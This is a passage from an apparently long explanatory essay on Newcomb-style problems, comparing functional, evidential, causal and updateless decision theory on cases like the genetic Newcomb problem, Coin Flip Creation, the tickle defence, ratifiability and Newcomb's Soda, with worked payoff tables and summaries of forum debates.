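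FDT's expected $501,000 for taking both boxes in the gene case is right about people who follow FDT, as long as carriers of the gene are as likely as anyone else to follow it. FDT seems open to the same complaint because those who took both boxes in the earlier group of 1,000 people averaged only $101,000. But if everyone in that group followed FDT, they would all take both boxes, half of them would lack the gene, and they would average exactly $501,000. By contrast, if everyone followed CDT in Newcomb's problem, a good predictor would leave nearly all their boxes empty.

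### Supposing the impossible

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that the theory lacks an essential part. FDT evaluates an option by supposing that a mathematical function has a certain output for a certain input. But the function has only one possible output for each input, so evaluating any option that FDT does not select means supposing something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159.

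Mathematicians sometimes reason from false assumptions, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. They accept that if the assumption were true, whatever follows from it would be true too. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, such as the claim that FDT recommends taking both boxes. By this standard, if FDT did recommend taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also be full and, Schwarz adds, contain a round square. FDT needs a rule that keeps the first conclusion and rejects the others, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not give one.

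Schwarz worries that supposing the impossible makes a chooser's probabilities inconsistent, because the chooser presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. He also finds it unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same if it gave a different answer to this one. If they would not, FDT might recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

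One reply is that all deliberation by a deterministic chooser is like this. Arbital points out that every option except the one that the procedure will output is impossible, and the chooser doesn't yet know which one that is. Some impossibilities are easier to see than others. Someone who has not noticed that 91 is 7 × 13 can sensibly wonder what would follow if it were prime. Nobody can sensibly suppose that it is prime on some occasions and not on others. According to Arbital, CDT makes the second kind of mistake when it changes one copy's output and leaves the rest alone. (It also gives the causal theorist's answer, which is that CDT imagines a change in a physical movement and makes no supposition about algorithms.)

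Yudkowsky and Soares add that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. This shows that people can reason coherently about impossible things. But mathematicians who do this are usually asking what they should believe if the conjecture turned out to be true. If FDT used that kind of supposition, a chooser who did not know whether she had the lesion might treat the output "smoke" as evidence about it, and FDT would have the same problem as EDT. FDT therefore needs a way to change the output without drawing that inference.

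Functional decision theory's formula takes the graph G as given. CDT needs a graph too, but Judea Pearl has explained how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In their examples they draw the arrows by hand, with one from the procedure to the predictor and none to the cancer. The formula then yields the verdicts they want, but it can't be used to check whether the arrows are in the right places.

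Schwarz asks why FDT does not use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the chooser imagines using a different decision function. They object that the chooser would also have to imagine the predictor responding to the new function, so we would still need a rule for what else changes. This objection is fair, but the proposal would at least avoid supposing something impossible. In the genetic problem, it would lead back to the original question, because we would have to ask whether someone who was the one-boxing kind of person would have had different genes.

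Even with the right arrows, logical influence can extend to a choice made before the agent was born. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. The man is certain that children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A follower of CDT with the same father would decline and be happier.

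A defender of FDT could deny that father and son are in the same situation, since their beliefs and observations differ. But Schwarz stipulates a close match, and FDT is supposed to tolerate small differences between a chooser and a predictor's model. The defender can also accept the result, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with the visible million. On that view, the son's procedure bears on whether he was ever born, but not on which genes he inherited.

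### When do two things compute the same function?

Subjunctive dependence requires two systems to compute the same function. Two calculators can both compute addition even if their circuits differ. But it is often hard to tell whether two systems compute the same function, for example when a predictor has a brain quite unlike the chooser's and works from a simplified model.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has all its inputs filled in and only one output. So a simulation of Andy in a blue room is not strictly the same computation as the real Andy in a green room. Yudkowsky expects the colour not to matter. If 999 out of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box in rooms of various colours, the real Andy very probably will too. But "very probably" describes a correlation, and FDT was supposed to distinguish dependence from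 correlation. Yudkowsky attaches a probability to the arrow, which gives sensible answers in such cases, though he calls the reasoning behind it "somewhat ad-hoc".

It is also hard to say which function a single machine computes. A calculator that has answered a thousand addition questions correctly fits both addition and a function that agrees with addition on those questions but differs on the next. The calculator's physical construction settles what it will display, and we then choose a function to describe it. One could object that logical decision theorists reverse this order when they treat the function as settling what the machine does. Yudkowsky can reply that he claims only that our uncertainty about the function behaves like uncertainty about a cause, but this leaves open which functions to put in the graph.

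The lack of a test hardly matters for a gene that merely adds a craving for the extra $1,000, because the gene does nothing that resembles working out what its carrier will decide. A gene that shapes how people weigh arguments is harder to classify. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

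## Where does a gene end and a decision procedure begin?

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box when the money depends on the output of the chooser's decision procedure, and both boxes when it depends on a gene that merely influences the choice. To follow this advice, a chooser has to know which kind of fact the predictor is reading. Commenters under *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* proposed several cases between a gene for eye colour, which is plainly not a decision procedure, and a program's full source code, which plainly contains one.

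| What Omega reads | How it is connected to the choice | Could someone learn it and still choose either way? |
|---|---|---|
| A gene for sneezing in bright light | Through a reflex | Yes, if they can hold the sneeze in |
| A flag in a program, common among one-boxers | Unknown | Yes, if the program's reasoning never consults the flag |
| Caspar42's two-boxing gene | Perhaps through reasoning, in some unknown way | Disputed |
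| A gene that fixes which decision theory a person follows | Through the theory | Only if they can abandon the theory |
| A program's full source code | The code includes the reasoning | Learning the code may amount to learning the choice |

Even the sneeze case has two versions, because some people may be unable to hold a sneeze in. The commenter who proposed the case saw no point in asking whether carriers should sneeze if the gene simply makes them do it. Neither version gives anyone a reason to sneeze in order to have the gene.

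### A flag in the source code

One commenter imagined that every AI program contains a constant named TMP3. Programs tend to take one box if TMP3 is true and both if it is false. Omega looks only at TMP3 when deciding whether to put in the million.

A program that can read its own code can look up the flag. Whatever the value turns out to be, the commenter argued, the program can still take both boxes without changing what Omega did, so it should. In the original problem, a program reading its own code might manage to prove what it will do. But such a proof would already take account of all the program's reasons, including any wish to prove the proof wrong. It would predict the decision without constraining it. (The commenter was not fully convinced by this and thought they might one-box anyway.)

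Unknowns replied that a flag that truly governs the choice leaves no such option. A program whose code makes it take one box will still take one box after reading that code. A person with a gene that governed the choice would be in the same position. They might decide to take both boxes and then feel an overwhelming desire to take one, or they might think again and change their mind, and it would feel to them like a normal choice.

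The commenter answered that a decision forced in this way would no longer be theirs. Unknowns then asked about a version of the original problem in which Omega announces that it was certain the commenter would one-box and has put in the million. Unknowns argued that if the commenter could still take both boxes, the original problem was no different from the genetic one. If they couldn't, Unknowns asked why that decision would be theirs when the genetic one was not. The commenter replied that Omega could never make this announcement to them, because it couldn't predict what they would do after hearing its prediction.

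The two seem to have had different flags in mind. Suppose someone overwrites TMP3 after Omega has looked at it but before the program chooses. If the choice changes, the program's reasoning uses the flag; otherwise, the flag was only a marker. In the extreme case, the program only looks up TMP3 and acts on it, so Omega can learn everything about how the program decides from the flag.

Unknowns is therefore right that, with some flags, a program can't learn the value and then do the opposite. But it doesn't follow that the program's choice has any bearing on the flag. A programmer may have set TMP3 to "true" on a whim, without working out what the program would conclude about the boxes.

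Another commenter suggested a closer analogue of a gene test, in which Omega runs a short program over each AI's code and correctly predicts the AI's choice 99% of the time. An AI might have reason to think the program doesn't work on it. If so, its choice gives it no evidence about the forecast, and it can take whatever it likes.

Full source code also allows something like the defiers who look into the box first, since a program could predict Omega's forecast and then do the opposite. Unknowns had barred the programs from looking at their own code, but someone pointed out that a subroutine for predicting Omega would have the same effect. This led a commenter to point out a real difference from the gene case, where both versions of the gene can exist. Some algorithms cannot exist alongside an Omega that always predicts them correctly.

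### A gene for a decision theory

The hardest case in the thread is a gene that determines which decision theory its carrier follows. Someone who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) has good evidence that they carry the gene for TDT. But they don't yet know whether it is a one-boxing or a two-boxing gene, because that depends on what TDT recommends.

This makes the reasoning circular. If TDT recommends taking one box, its followers have full boxes and would apparently gain by taking both. If it recommends taking both, the TDT gene is a two-boxing gene and their boxes are empty. The commenter who raised the problem was inclined to take one box, reasoning that choosing TDT's output settles whether the TDT gene is a one-boxing or a two-boxing gene.

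Another commenter asked how Omega knows what a gene does. Omega might have something like a textbook that lists a certain DNA sequence as leading to two-boxing. Or it might have followed the reasoning that the gene produces and found that it ends in two-boxing. The commenter saw no difference between the second case and the original problem.

FDT supports this distinction. The contents of the box depend on where the reasoning leads if Omega follows that reasoning, but not if Omega only matches a sequence of letters. So FDT can recommend one box or two for the same gene, with the same effect on its carrier's mind, depending on how Omega uses the gene. But somebody had to find out that the sequence goes with two-boxing before a textbook could list it.

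### How Omega picked the gene

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), considered that history. He supposed that a follower of UDT chooses between two ways the mathematics could turn out. In one, UDT recommends taking one box in the genetic problem, and the genes associated with two-boxing are those that cause compulsions or lead to unrelated decision procedures. In the other, UDT recommends taking both boxes, and genes that lead to UDT are also associated with two-boxing.

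Whether it is better to take one box or both depends on how Omega chose the gene. If Omega picked a human gene at random and it happened to correlate with two-boxing, UDT's recommendation doesn't affect who gets a full box, so followers of UDT should take both boxes and gain $1,000. But suppose Omega looked for the most common gene that correlates with two-boxing.

For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 600 follow UDT and carry a gene for it, 250 carry a gene that compels them to take both boxes, and the remaining 150 have neither gene and take one box.

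| | If UDT recommends one box | If UDT recommends both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest gene among two-boxers | The compulsion gene | The UDT gene |
| People with full boxes | 750 | 400 |
| Each UDT follower gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Each compulsive two-boxer gets | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here followers of UDT should take one box. If the two genes swapped frequencies, Omega would test for the compulsion gene whatever UDT recommended, and followers of UDT should take both boxes.

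In this example, UDT's recommendation affects which gene is most common among two-boxers, and Omega pays according to that. No choice changes anybody's DNA. This kind of influence is much easier to accept than power over one's ancestry, because which gene counts as the "two-boxing gene" depends on what its carriers do.

Wei Dai used the same point to distinguish the box problem from the chewing-gum case. In Yudkowsky's story, CGTA causes both gum chewing and abscesses by coincidence. Nothing searches for genes that correlate with chewing gum and then gives their carriers abscesses. Caspar42, who had meant something like the most common gene, was not persuaded. He said that a carrier's body always reads CGTA, just as Omega always reads the two-boxing gene. That is true, but if carriers reasoned their way out of chewing gum, CGTA would still cause abscesses after it stopped correlating with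 chewing. Omega, however, might no longer test for a gene that had stopped correlating with two-boxing.

This helps the chooser only if the people whose choices gave the gene its label reasoned as the chooser does. One commenter said the study plays the role that a simulation plays in the original problem. If its participants chose on impulse, or had never heard of such results, their choices are little evidence of what careful reasoning would output, and the chooser can take both boxes. Caspar42 asked whether treating studies as simulations would turn TDT into evidential decision theory (EDT). The commenter agreed that the two theories become very similar when the evidence is about the unknown output of one's own decision problem.

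### Coin Flip Creation

Johannes Treutlein wanted a case without this ambiguity, in which EDT would recommend one box and logical decision theories would recommend both. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, he replaced the gene with a coin. Omega tells you that it created you and flipped a coin on the day you were born. If it came up heads, Omega made you someone who would take one box in this problem, and it filled the opaque box. If it came up tails, Omega made you someone who would take both boxes, and it left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega did this. It may have given you a decision theory, or added a single fixed rule to an otherwise ordinary human brain.

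Treutlein argues that one-boxing is the winning choice. Someone who takes one box discovers that the coin came up heads and gets the million. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes because the choice does not cause the coin's result. TDT seems to recommend the same, since a coin is not a decision algorithm and its result doesn't depend on what any algorithm outputs. Treutlein thinks both theories ignore useful evidence.

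A commenter objected with a story about three gurus who teach orphans CDT, EDT and logical decision theory. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each guru one child from each group. The children grow up and try to do what they learned.

| Guru | Child created after heads | Child created after tails | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Tries to take both, but takes one and gets $1,000,000 | Takes both and gets $1,000 | $500,500 |
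| EDT | Takes one and gets $1,000,000 | Tries to take one, but takes both and gets $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Logical decision theory | Tries to take both, but takes one and gets $1,000,000 | Takes both and gets $1,000 | $500,500 |

Each guru has one rich pupil and one poor one. The commenter concluded that EDT deserves no credit for the heads children's winnings, because a tails child who believes in EDT still gets $1,000.

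Treutlein replied that the gurus would have to change the children's decision algorithms, and then the correlation would disappear. Alternatively, Omega could have arranged for the children to find only the right guru convincing, so that nobody would try to do one thing and end up doing another. He joked that perhaps Omega makes tails people think of guru stories so that they reject EDT.

This reply avoids the oddity of children who decide to do one thing and find themselves doing another, but it makes the choice of theory look even less useful. If only the heads children find EDT convincing, the coin made them rich, and their belief in EDT is another result of the same flip. No guru could raise the children's average winnings. The story doesn't support two-boxing either, since the pupils of all three gurus do equally well.

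A defender of FDT agreed in the comments that the theory takes both boxes but denied that this was a mistake. After tails, a follower of FDT gets only $1,000, but they could never have switched to EDT, because Omega would have made them a two-boxer anyway. After heads, Omega has made them a one-boxer, so they no longer follow unmodified FDT.

In March 2022 a defender of FDT argued that Coin Flip Creation is not a proper decision problem, because the coin has already picked the agent's procedure. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent can sensibly ask which procedure it would want to run, and the answer is a procedure that takes only one box.

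Treutlein anticipated some of this, conceding that an outside observer would see Omega forcing people to pick one option or the other. But he argued that physics determines everyone's choices, and people still have to treat their own decisions as open until they make them. He is right that determinism alone doesn't make a problem improper, but in the original problem a person who reasons differently gets a different forecast, while the result of the coin flip doesn't depend on how the person reasons.

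Treutlein was unsure what UDT would recommend, but guessed that it would recommend taking both boxes. Two commenters thought that a selfish follower of UDT would take only one. The first argued that such an agent could prove from the story that one-boxing comes with the million. The second said that the choice settles which world the agent is in, since Omega would never have put a one-boxer in the tails world. Treutlein answered that this reasoning would also imply that people with an unknown lesion should not smoke, and that it might make UDT equivalent to a version of EDT.

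If the coin is a quantum device and each result happens in a different branch of the world, half of the created people get the million whatever anyone decides, and one-boxing is only evidence that you are in that half. Treutlein accepts that someone who cares equally about all the created people should be indifferent.

### From a cause to a predictor

Treutlein also describes a second version, in which Omega flips the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the box according to the result. The same people take one box and get the million as in the first version. He expects UDT to take one box in the second version even if it took both boxes in the first, and he finds it confusing that the best choice should change when the correlation and payoffs don't.

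MacAskill made a broader form of this complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose that a physical process S, such as a lesion, inclines people to take one box and causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats the connection as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the money through another agent, who examines S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and fills that person's box. MacAskill presumes that FDT will now recommend taking one box, because an agent is making a prediction.

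MacAskill finds the difference arbitrary. The agent might be very simple, with no idea what it was doing, or it might understand the situation partly or completely. FDT's advice would have to switch somewhere along this range. He also imagines S itself gradually becoming more complicated until it resembles a predictor, and doubts that a tiny physical change in S could alter what a person ought to do.

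One answer is that adding an agent doesn't change FDT's advice. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, a defender of FDT who posts as Heighn points out that MacAskill's agent looks at the lesion and not at the chooser's brain. So the agent's forecast doesn't subjunctively depend on the chooser's decision procedure. The genetic problem already has this structure. Omega is an agent, but FDT still recommends taking both boxes because Omega only checks for a gene.

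This seems the best answer to MacAskill's first example. It is less help with his range of cases, because at some point the agent does start working out what the chooser will decide. But the strength of the dependence can grow gradually. Let d be the amount by which outputting "one box" instead of "both boxes" would raise the probability of a full box. Under FDT, the advantage of taking one box is:

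d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

| d | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.9 | $899,000 |

FDT's advice switches at 0.001, but near that point following it makes little difference to expected value. Every theory that compares expected values has thresholds like this. The remaining part of MacAskill's objection is that nobody has a general method for finding d. We can't use the formula to work out how much the forecast of an agent with only partial understanding depends on the chooser's reasoning.

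*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, proposes a test for agents. An agent should look for a match between its decisions and something else in the world, one it can check and profit from. If it finds none, it should follow CDT. The post applies this test to MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. MacAskill argued that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad. The post replies that we can translate one display into the other, and that an agent needs nothing more in order to choose.

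On this approach, a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing gives no reason to take one box. To establish a usable match, we would need to see the gene change with the decision. The post then goes through a range of predictors:

| Predictor | Advice |
|---|---|
| One who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both | Take both |
| A perceptive person relying on gut feeling | Usually take both |
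| Omega running a full simulation | Take one |
| Omega simulating someone who can tell whether they are in the simulation | Take one if simulated, both if real |

The advice therefore switches twice, and according to the post, both changes are correct responses to what the chooser can exploit. The drawback is that two people facing the same predictor may get different advice because one is better at finding matches. MacAskill would also object to the nationality case. He thinks the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor made its forecasts, so a theory that recommends two-boxing against most ordinary methods of prediction loses much of its motivation.

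The blogger Bentham's Bulldog offered a stricter comparison in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026). One predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Another simulates each person with the same accuracy and is wrong about exactly the people whose gene and choice do not match, so the two predictors always give the same forecast. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT takes both boxes when the predictor uses the gene and one box when it uses the simulation, and that no sensible theory would treat the two cases differently. If both predictors sent their forecasts to the box and the earlier signal decided the contents, it would not matter which arrived first.

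A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that FDT takes both boxes in each case. When someone's reasoning leads them to act against their gene, the simulation still follows the gene. So FDT's advice has no effect on the simulated choice, and FDT should treat the simulation as an elaborate gene test.

This reply works because the simulation makes revealing mistakes. In Treutlein's second version it makes none, because the coin, the simulation and the choice always agree. A defender of FDT then has to say that two methods whose results always match can differ in what they depend on. Followers of CDT say something similar about causes. Suppose that everyone with a certain lesion smokes and nobody else does. One insurer fines people it sees smoking, and another fines people who have the lesion. Both fine the same people, but only the first gives a follower of CDT a reason not to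 smoke. Bentham's Bulldog could limit the principle to predictions, but the argument that knowing one result means knowing the other applies to the insurers too.

### When the chooser's existence depends on the choice

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a post from early 2011, changes the reward from money to life. Omega shows you two boxes, each containing $100, and lets you take both or only Box B. Omega then tells you that you were created by a god called Prometheus, who had many blueprints for human embryos and brought to life only those he predicted would grow into people who take only Box B. His predictions were very accurate but not perfect.

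Taking both boxes now pays $200 instead of $100, and nothing you do can make you vanish, so CDT recommends both. EDT does too, because you already know that you exist and taking one box gives you no further evidence of that. FDT recommends Box B alone if Prometheus made his guess by working out how the embryo would later decide. If he was right 99% of the time, a future one-boxer had a 99% chance of life and a future two-boxer had a 1% chance. These recommendations reverse those in the genetic problem, where EDT recommends one box and FDT recommends both.

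Forgoing $100 in order to have been born may seem reasonable, but the advice is harder to accept when the sacrifice is greater. The commenter ArisKatsaris imagined that Prometheus created only people who would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. ArisKatsaris would take the million. Bentham's Bulldog has a similar case in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years later. He argues that people who are already awake gain nothing by cutting off a leg. A defender of FDT can answer that people with this attitude would mostly never have woken up. That is a good reason to want the disposition beforehand, but the two sides disagree about whether it is a reason to cut off the leg thirty years later.

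The 2011 post then replaces Prometheus with natural selection, nicknamed Azathoth. You exist because your ancestors had children, and you inherited the tendencies that led them to do so. The post suggests that if one-boxers should act as Prometheus required, they should also have as many children as possible, even by cheating or violence. It presents this as a conclusion for readers to refute.

Several commenters thought the comparison broke down because evolution doesn't make forecasts about anyone. One called the case equivalent to the smoking lesion, since your genes reached you before you decided anything about children. Another thought it was closer to Newcomb's problem, because the lesion is linked only to an urge, while reproduction is linked to the whole process by which people decide. On this view, if a gene shapes decisions about having children, deciding not to have children changes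 what the gene does, and so affects the ancestors who carried it. Someone replied that those ancestors had children regardless, as the reader's existence shows.

The ancestors' choices depend on the same procedure as their descendant's only if they faced much the same question and reasoned about it in much the same way. Human ancestors did not deliberate about Prometheus or Newcomb's problem. One commenter imagined a planet where this condition might hold. Conditions there stay almost the same for a vast number of generations, and a regular catastrophe destroys everything except the spores of the next generation, so nobody can leave a message or build on earlier discoveries. Each generation would face the same decisions as its parents, with the same inherited ways of thinking about them. The commenter would take the post's argument very seriously on that planet, but not on Earth.

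## After deliberation, is the choice still evidence about the gene?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking one box in the genetic problem because doing so is a sign of lacking the gene. But a sign is useful only to someone who doesn't already know what it indicates. Someone who has thought about the boxes for an hour knows a good deal about what they want and which arguments persuade them. Some philosophers have argued that the choice then reveals nothing more about its causes.

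### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells made this argument in the early 1980s to defend EDT in cases like the smoking lesion. It applies if the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving that they can notice. Once they have noticed the craving, choosing to smoke gives them no further evidence about the gene. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, after the craving, or "tickle".

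In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 carry the gene. The craving affects 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. These rates are the same for carriers and non-carriers because the gene affects smoking only through the craving.

| | Smokers | Carriers among them | Non-smokers | Carriers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
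| Craving | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| No craving | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

A doctor who knows only that someone smokes should raise the probability of the gene from 50% to 74%. A smoker who feels the craving should already put it at 90%, and it stays there whether they smoke or not. The craving screens off the smoking:

P(gene given craving and smoking) = P(gene given craving) = 0.9

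To see how this affects EDT's advice, suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to everyone, that avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and that all carriers get cancer and nobody else does.

| What the chooser knows about the craving | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $261,000 | $740,000 |
| They have it | $101,000 | $100,000 |
| They don't have it | $901,000 | $900,000 |

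Either answer about the craving is enough to make EDT agree with causal decision theory (CDT), which recommended smoking all along.

Eells thought the same reasoning applied to Newcomb's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rational player's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, so under EDT, a player who knows those beliefs and desires should take both boxes. On this reasoning, defenders of EDT no longer have to advise anyone against smoking, but they also lose the recommendation to take one box, which attracts many people to the theory.

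### A gene that acts on reasoning

For EDT to recommend smoking, the craving has to account for almost the whole correlation. Suppose that among people who feel the craving, 80.2% of carriers smoke and 80% of non-carriers do. Nobody could detect this difference in a group of 1,000. Yet the probability of the gene is now 90.02% for someone who smokes and 89.91% for someone who doesn't. As with the boxes, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough, and EDT again recommends not smoking, by about $130.

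Critics of Eells doubted that people know themselves this well. David Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some people don't know their own desires, or don't choose according to them, and that such people should still be able to use decision theory for guidance. Paul Horwich added that a person may know exactly what they believe and want without knowing how this leads to a choice. They might doubt, for example, that they choose by working out expected values, and they would then learn something new from their choice.

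The genetic problem makes Horwich's point hard to avoid. In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar42 described the workings of the two-boxing gene as mysterious. It might even make a carrier feel sure that they don't have it. Suppose that 500 people have noticed that they find the dominance argument persuasive, and that 450 of them are carriers. If the gene also affects whether people act on the argument, the group might divide like this:

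| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 20 | 430 |
| Non-carriers | 30 | 20 |
| Share with a full box | 60% | 4% |

Everyone in this table has noticed the same tickle, but EDT still values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at about $45,000.

A defender of Eells can tell these people to examine their inclinations more closely. Eells developed a dynamic version of the defence, in which the chooser keeps track of their inclinations while deliberating. If they notice that they lean towards both boxes, they treat this as further evidence about the gene, recalculate the value of each option, and check which way they lean now. Philosophers call the facts that a chooser notices about their own deliberation "metatickles". But however often the chooser checks, something must happen between the last check and the choice. If the gene has any influence at that stage, the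 choice gives evidence about the gene that no earlier check could have supplied. Huttegger, who extended this approach to Newcomb's problem in 2023, accepts that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the chooser's decision-making than the chooser does. A researcher who has matched thousands of genomes with choices may well know more about it than the chooser.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong essay that defends evidential reasoning, argues that the tickle defence changes the problem, because a gene that makes people feel an urge to chew gum is different from a gene that makes them chew it, and noticing an urge helps only with the first. This seems right about the genetic Newcomb problem, which links the gene to what people finally do. It is less convincing about gum, since it's hard to imagine a gene that makes people chew except by making them want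 to.

Howard Sobel also objected that EDT gives the wrong reason even where the defence yields the right advice. In the smoking example, CDT permits smoking because smoking doesn't cause cancer, whereas EDT permits it because the smoker has noticed a craving or the lack of one. If the smoker were too distracted to notice, EDT would advise against smoking, even though smoking would be just as harmless.

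### Between deciding and acting

People usually have a moment between making a decision and carrying it out. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its standard form, made use of this moment in the 1983 edition. He proposed that a decision should be "ratifiable", meaning that someone who had made it would still find carrying it out at least as good as doing something else. In symbols, a decision for A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

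V(A, given a decision for A) ≥ V(B, given a decision for A)

Vassend describes a chooser who conditions on having decided. In the genetic problem, suppose that 90% of people who decide to take one box lack the gene and 90% of those who decide to take both have it. Suppose also that, once the decision is known, the hand movement that follows it gives no further information about the gene.

| Decision already made | Chance of a full box | EDT value of then taking one | EDT value of then taking both | Ratifiable? |
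|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Both boxes | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | Yes |

Someone who has decided to take one box already has the good news, and would now prefer to take the extra $1,000 as well. Taking both boxes is the only decision a person would still prefer after making it.

Ratifiability works like the tickle defence, with the decision as the tickle. This improves on the original defence because people who are unsure what they want, or how they reached a conclusion, can usually say what they have decided. It also moves the last unobserved step closer to the act.

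It doesn't remove that step, though. Suppose that 500 people decide on one box, and 450 of them lack the gene. At the last second 20 of them take both boxes, and half of these 20 are carriers, so they have a 50% chance of a full box. Of the 480 who keep to their decision, 440 find the million. For someone who has decided on one box, EDT therefore values taking one at about $917,000 and taking both at $501,000, which makes one-boxing ratifiable. Jeffrey's test fails if the gene affects last-second changes of mind, just as Eells's fails if the gene affects reasoning. Another problem arises if nobody ever departs from their decision, because the value of taking both boxes after deciding on one then depends on an event with a probability of zero.

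The test also doesn't compare one decision with another. Deciding on one box is still far better news than deciding on both, with an expected payoff of $900,000 against $101,000. Someone who thinks they really choose the decision, and that the hand movement follows automatically, could apply EDT to decisions and take one box. Jeffrey's rule forbids this, but the sums in the table don't show why the comparison between acts should come first.

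Sometimes no option passes. Suppose most people who decide on the first of two medicines have a gene that makes it harmful to them, and most who decide on the second have a gene that makes that one harmful. Whichever medicine a patient decides on, they will have reason to want the other.

### Whose choices did the study record?

All these calculations apply percentages from a study to someone who was not in it. Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda example replaces the gene with a soda that experimenters hand out. Each participant in a double-blind trial drinks one of two sodas, then picks chocolate or vanilla ice cream. One soda produces a strong but "entirely subconscious" desire for chocolate, and the other does the same for vanilla. People who drank the soda that produces the desire for chocolate receive $1,000,000, and people who eat vanilla receive $1,000. The choice matches the soda 90% of the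 time.

Since nobody can notice the desire, the tickle defence doesn't apply. Under EDT, the expected value of choosing chocolate is $900,000 and that of choosing vanilla is $101,000, the same figures as for the boxes. CDT recommends vanilla, because the participant has already drunk the soda.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that the right choice depends on what the earlier participants knew. A study has to describe its participants correctly, and they also have to resemble the person now relying on it. In the essay's chewing gum example, if the participants had never heard of a link between gum and the gene, someone who avoids gum because of the study is doing something none of them did, so avoiding it gives that person no good news about the gene. If the participants knew as much as the reader does, and some of them had also reasoned about the evidence, their choices are a much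 better guide.

The essay compares the uninformed case to that of a patient who gives the hospital a false address while waiting for the results of a lung biopsy. The absence of bad news doesn't make cancer any less likely, because she wouldn't have received a letter whatever the result.

Knowing how one reached a choice can even reverse what the choice is evidence for. In another of the essay's examples, people press button A or button B. 90% of those with a gene for long life press A without thinking, while 10% of those with a gene for early death press A because they reasoned that it is a good sign. If the two groups are the same size, nine in ten of those who press A will live long. But anyone who presses A because of that reasoning is certain to have the gene for early death.

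How similar do the participants have to be? Let w be the probability that a chooser's decision follows the soda as the participants' decisions did. Otherwise, suppose that it has nothing to do with the soda, and that half of all participants get each kind. The advantage of chocolate under EDT is then:

w × 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $1,000

| w | EDT value of chocolate | EDT value of vanilla |
|---|---|---|
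| 1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 0.1 | $540,000 | $461,000 |
| 0.01 | $504,000 | $497,000 |
| 0.00125 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT favours chocolate as long as the chance that the study applies is more than 1 in 800. So a follower of EDT can't ignore the study just because its participants may have chosen on impulse. To ignore it, they would have to be nearly certain that it doesn't apply to them, or have some reason, as in the button example, to think that the correlation might run the other way for people like them.

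A commenter on the essay thought that Newcomb's Soda provides this near-certainty. The commenter argued that the experimenters assign the sodas without regard to what anyone believes about decision theory, so if 90% of choices match, few participants can have acted on a prior commitment to CDT or EDT, and a person who does is an exception. The essay's author replied, much as Caspar42 did about the gene, that the soda might influence which theory people find convincing. The commenter answered that resolving today to follow EDT would then be pointless, because anyone who gets the vanilla soda will abandon it.

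The author's reply has a further problem. If the soda works by making people find EDT convincing, then finding it convincing is a tickle. A participant who notices this conviction can already be fairly confident of having drunk the chocolate soda, and can eat vanilla and collect the extra $1,000. The choice of ice cream remains evidence about the soda only if the soda also affects whether people who notice their conviction go on to eat vanilla.

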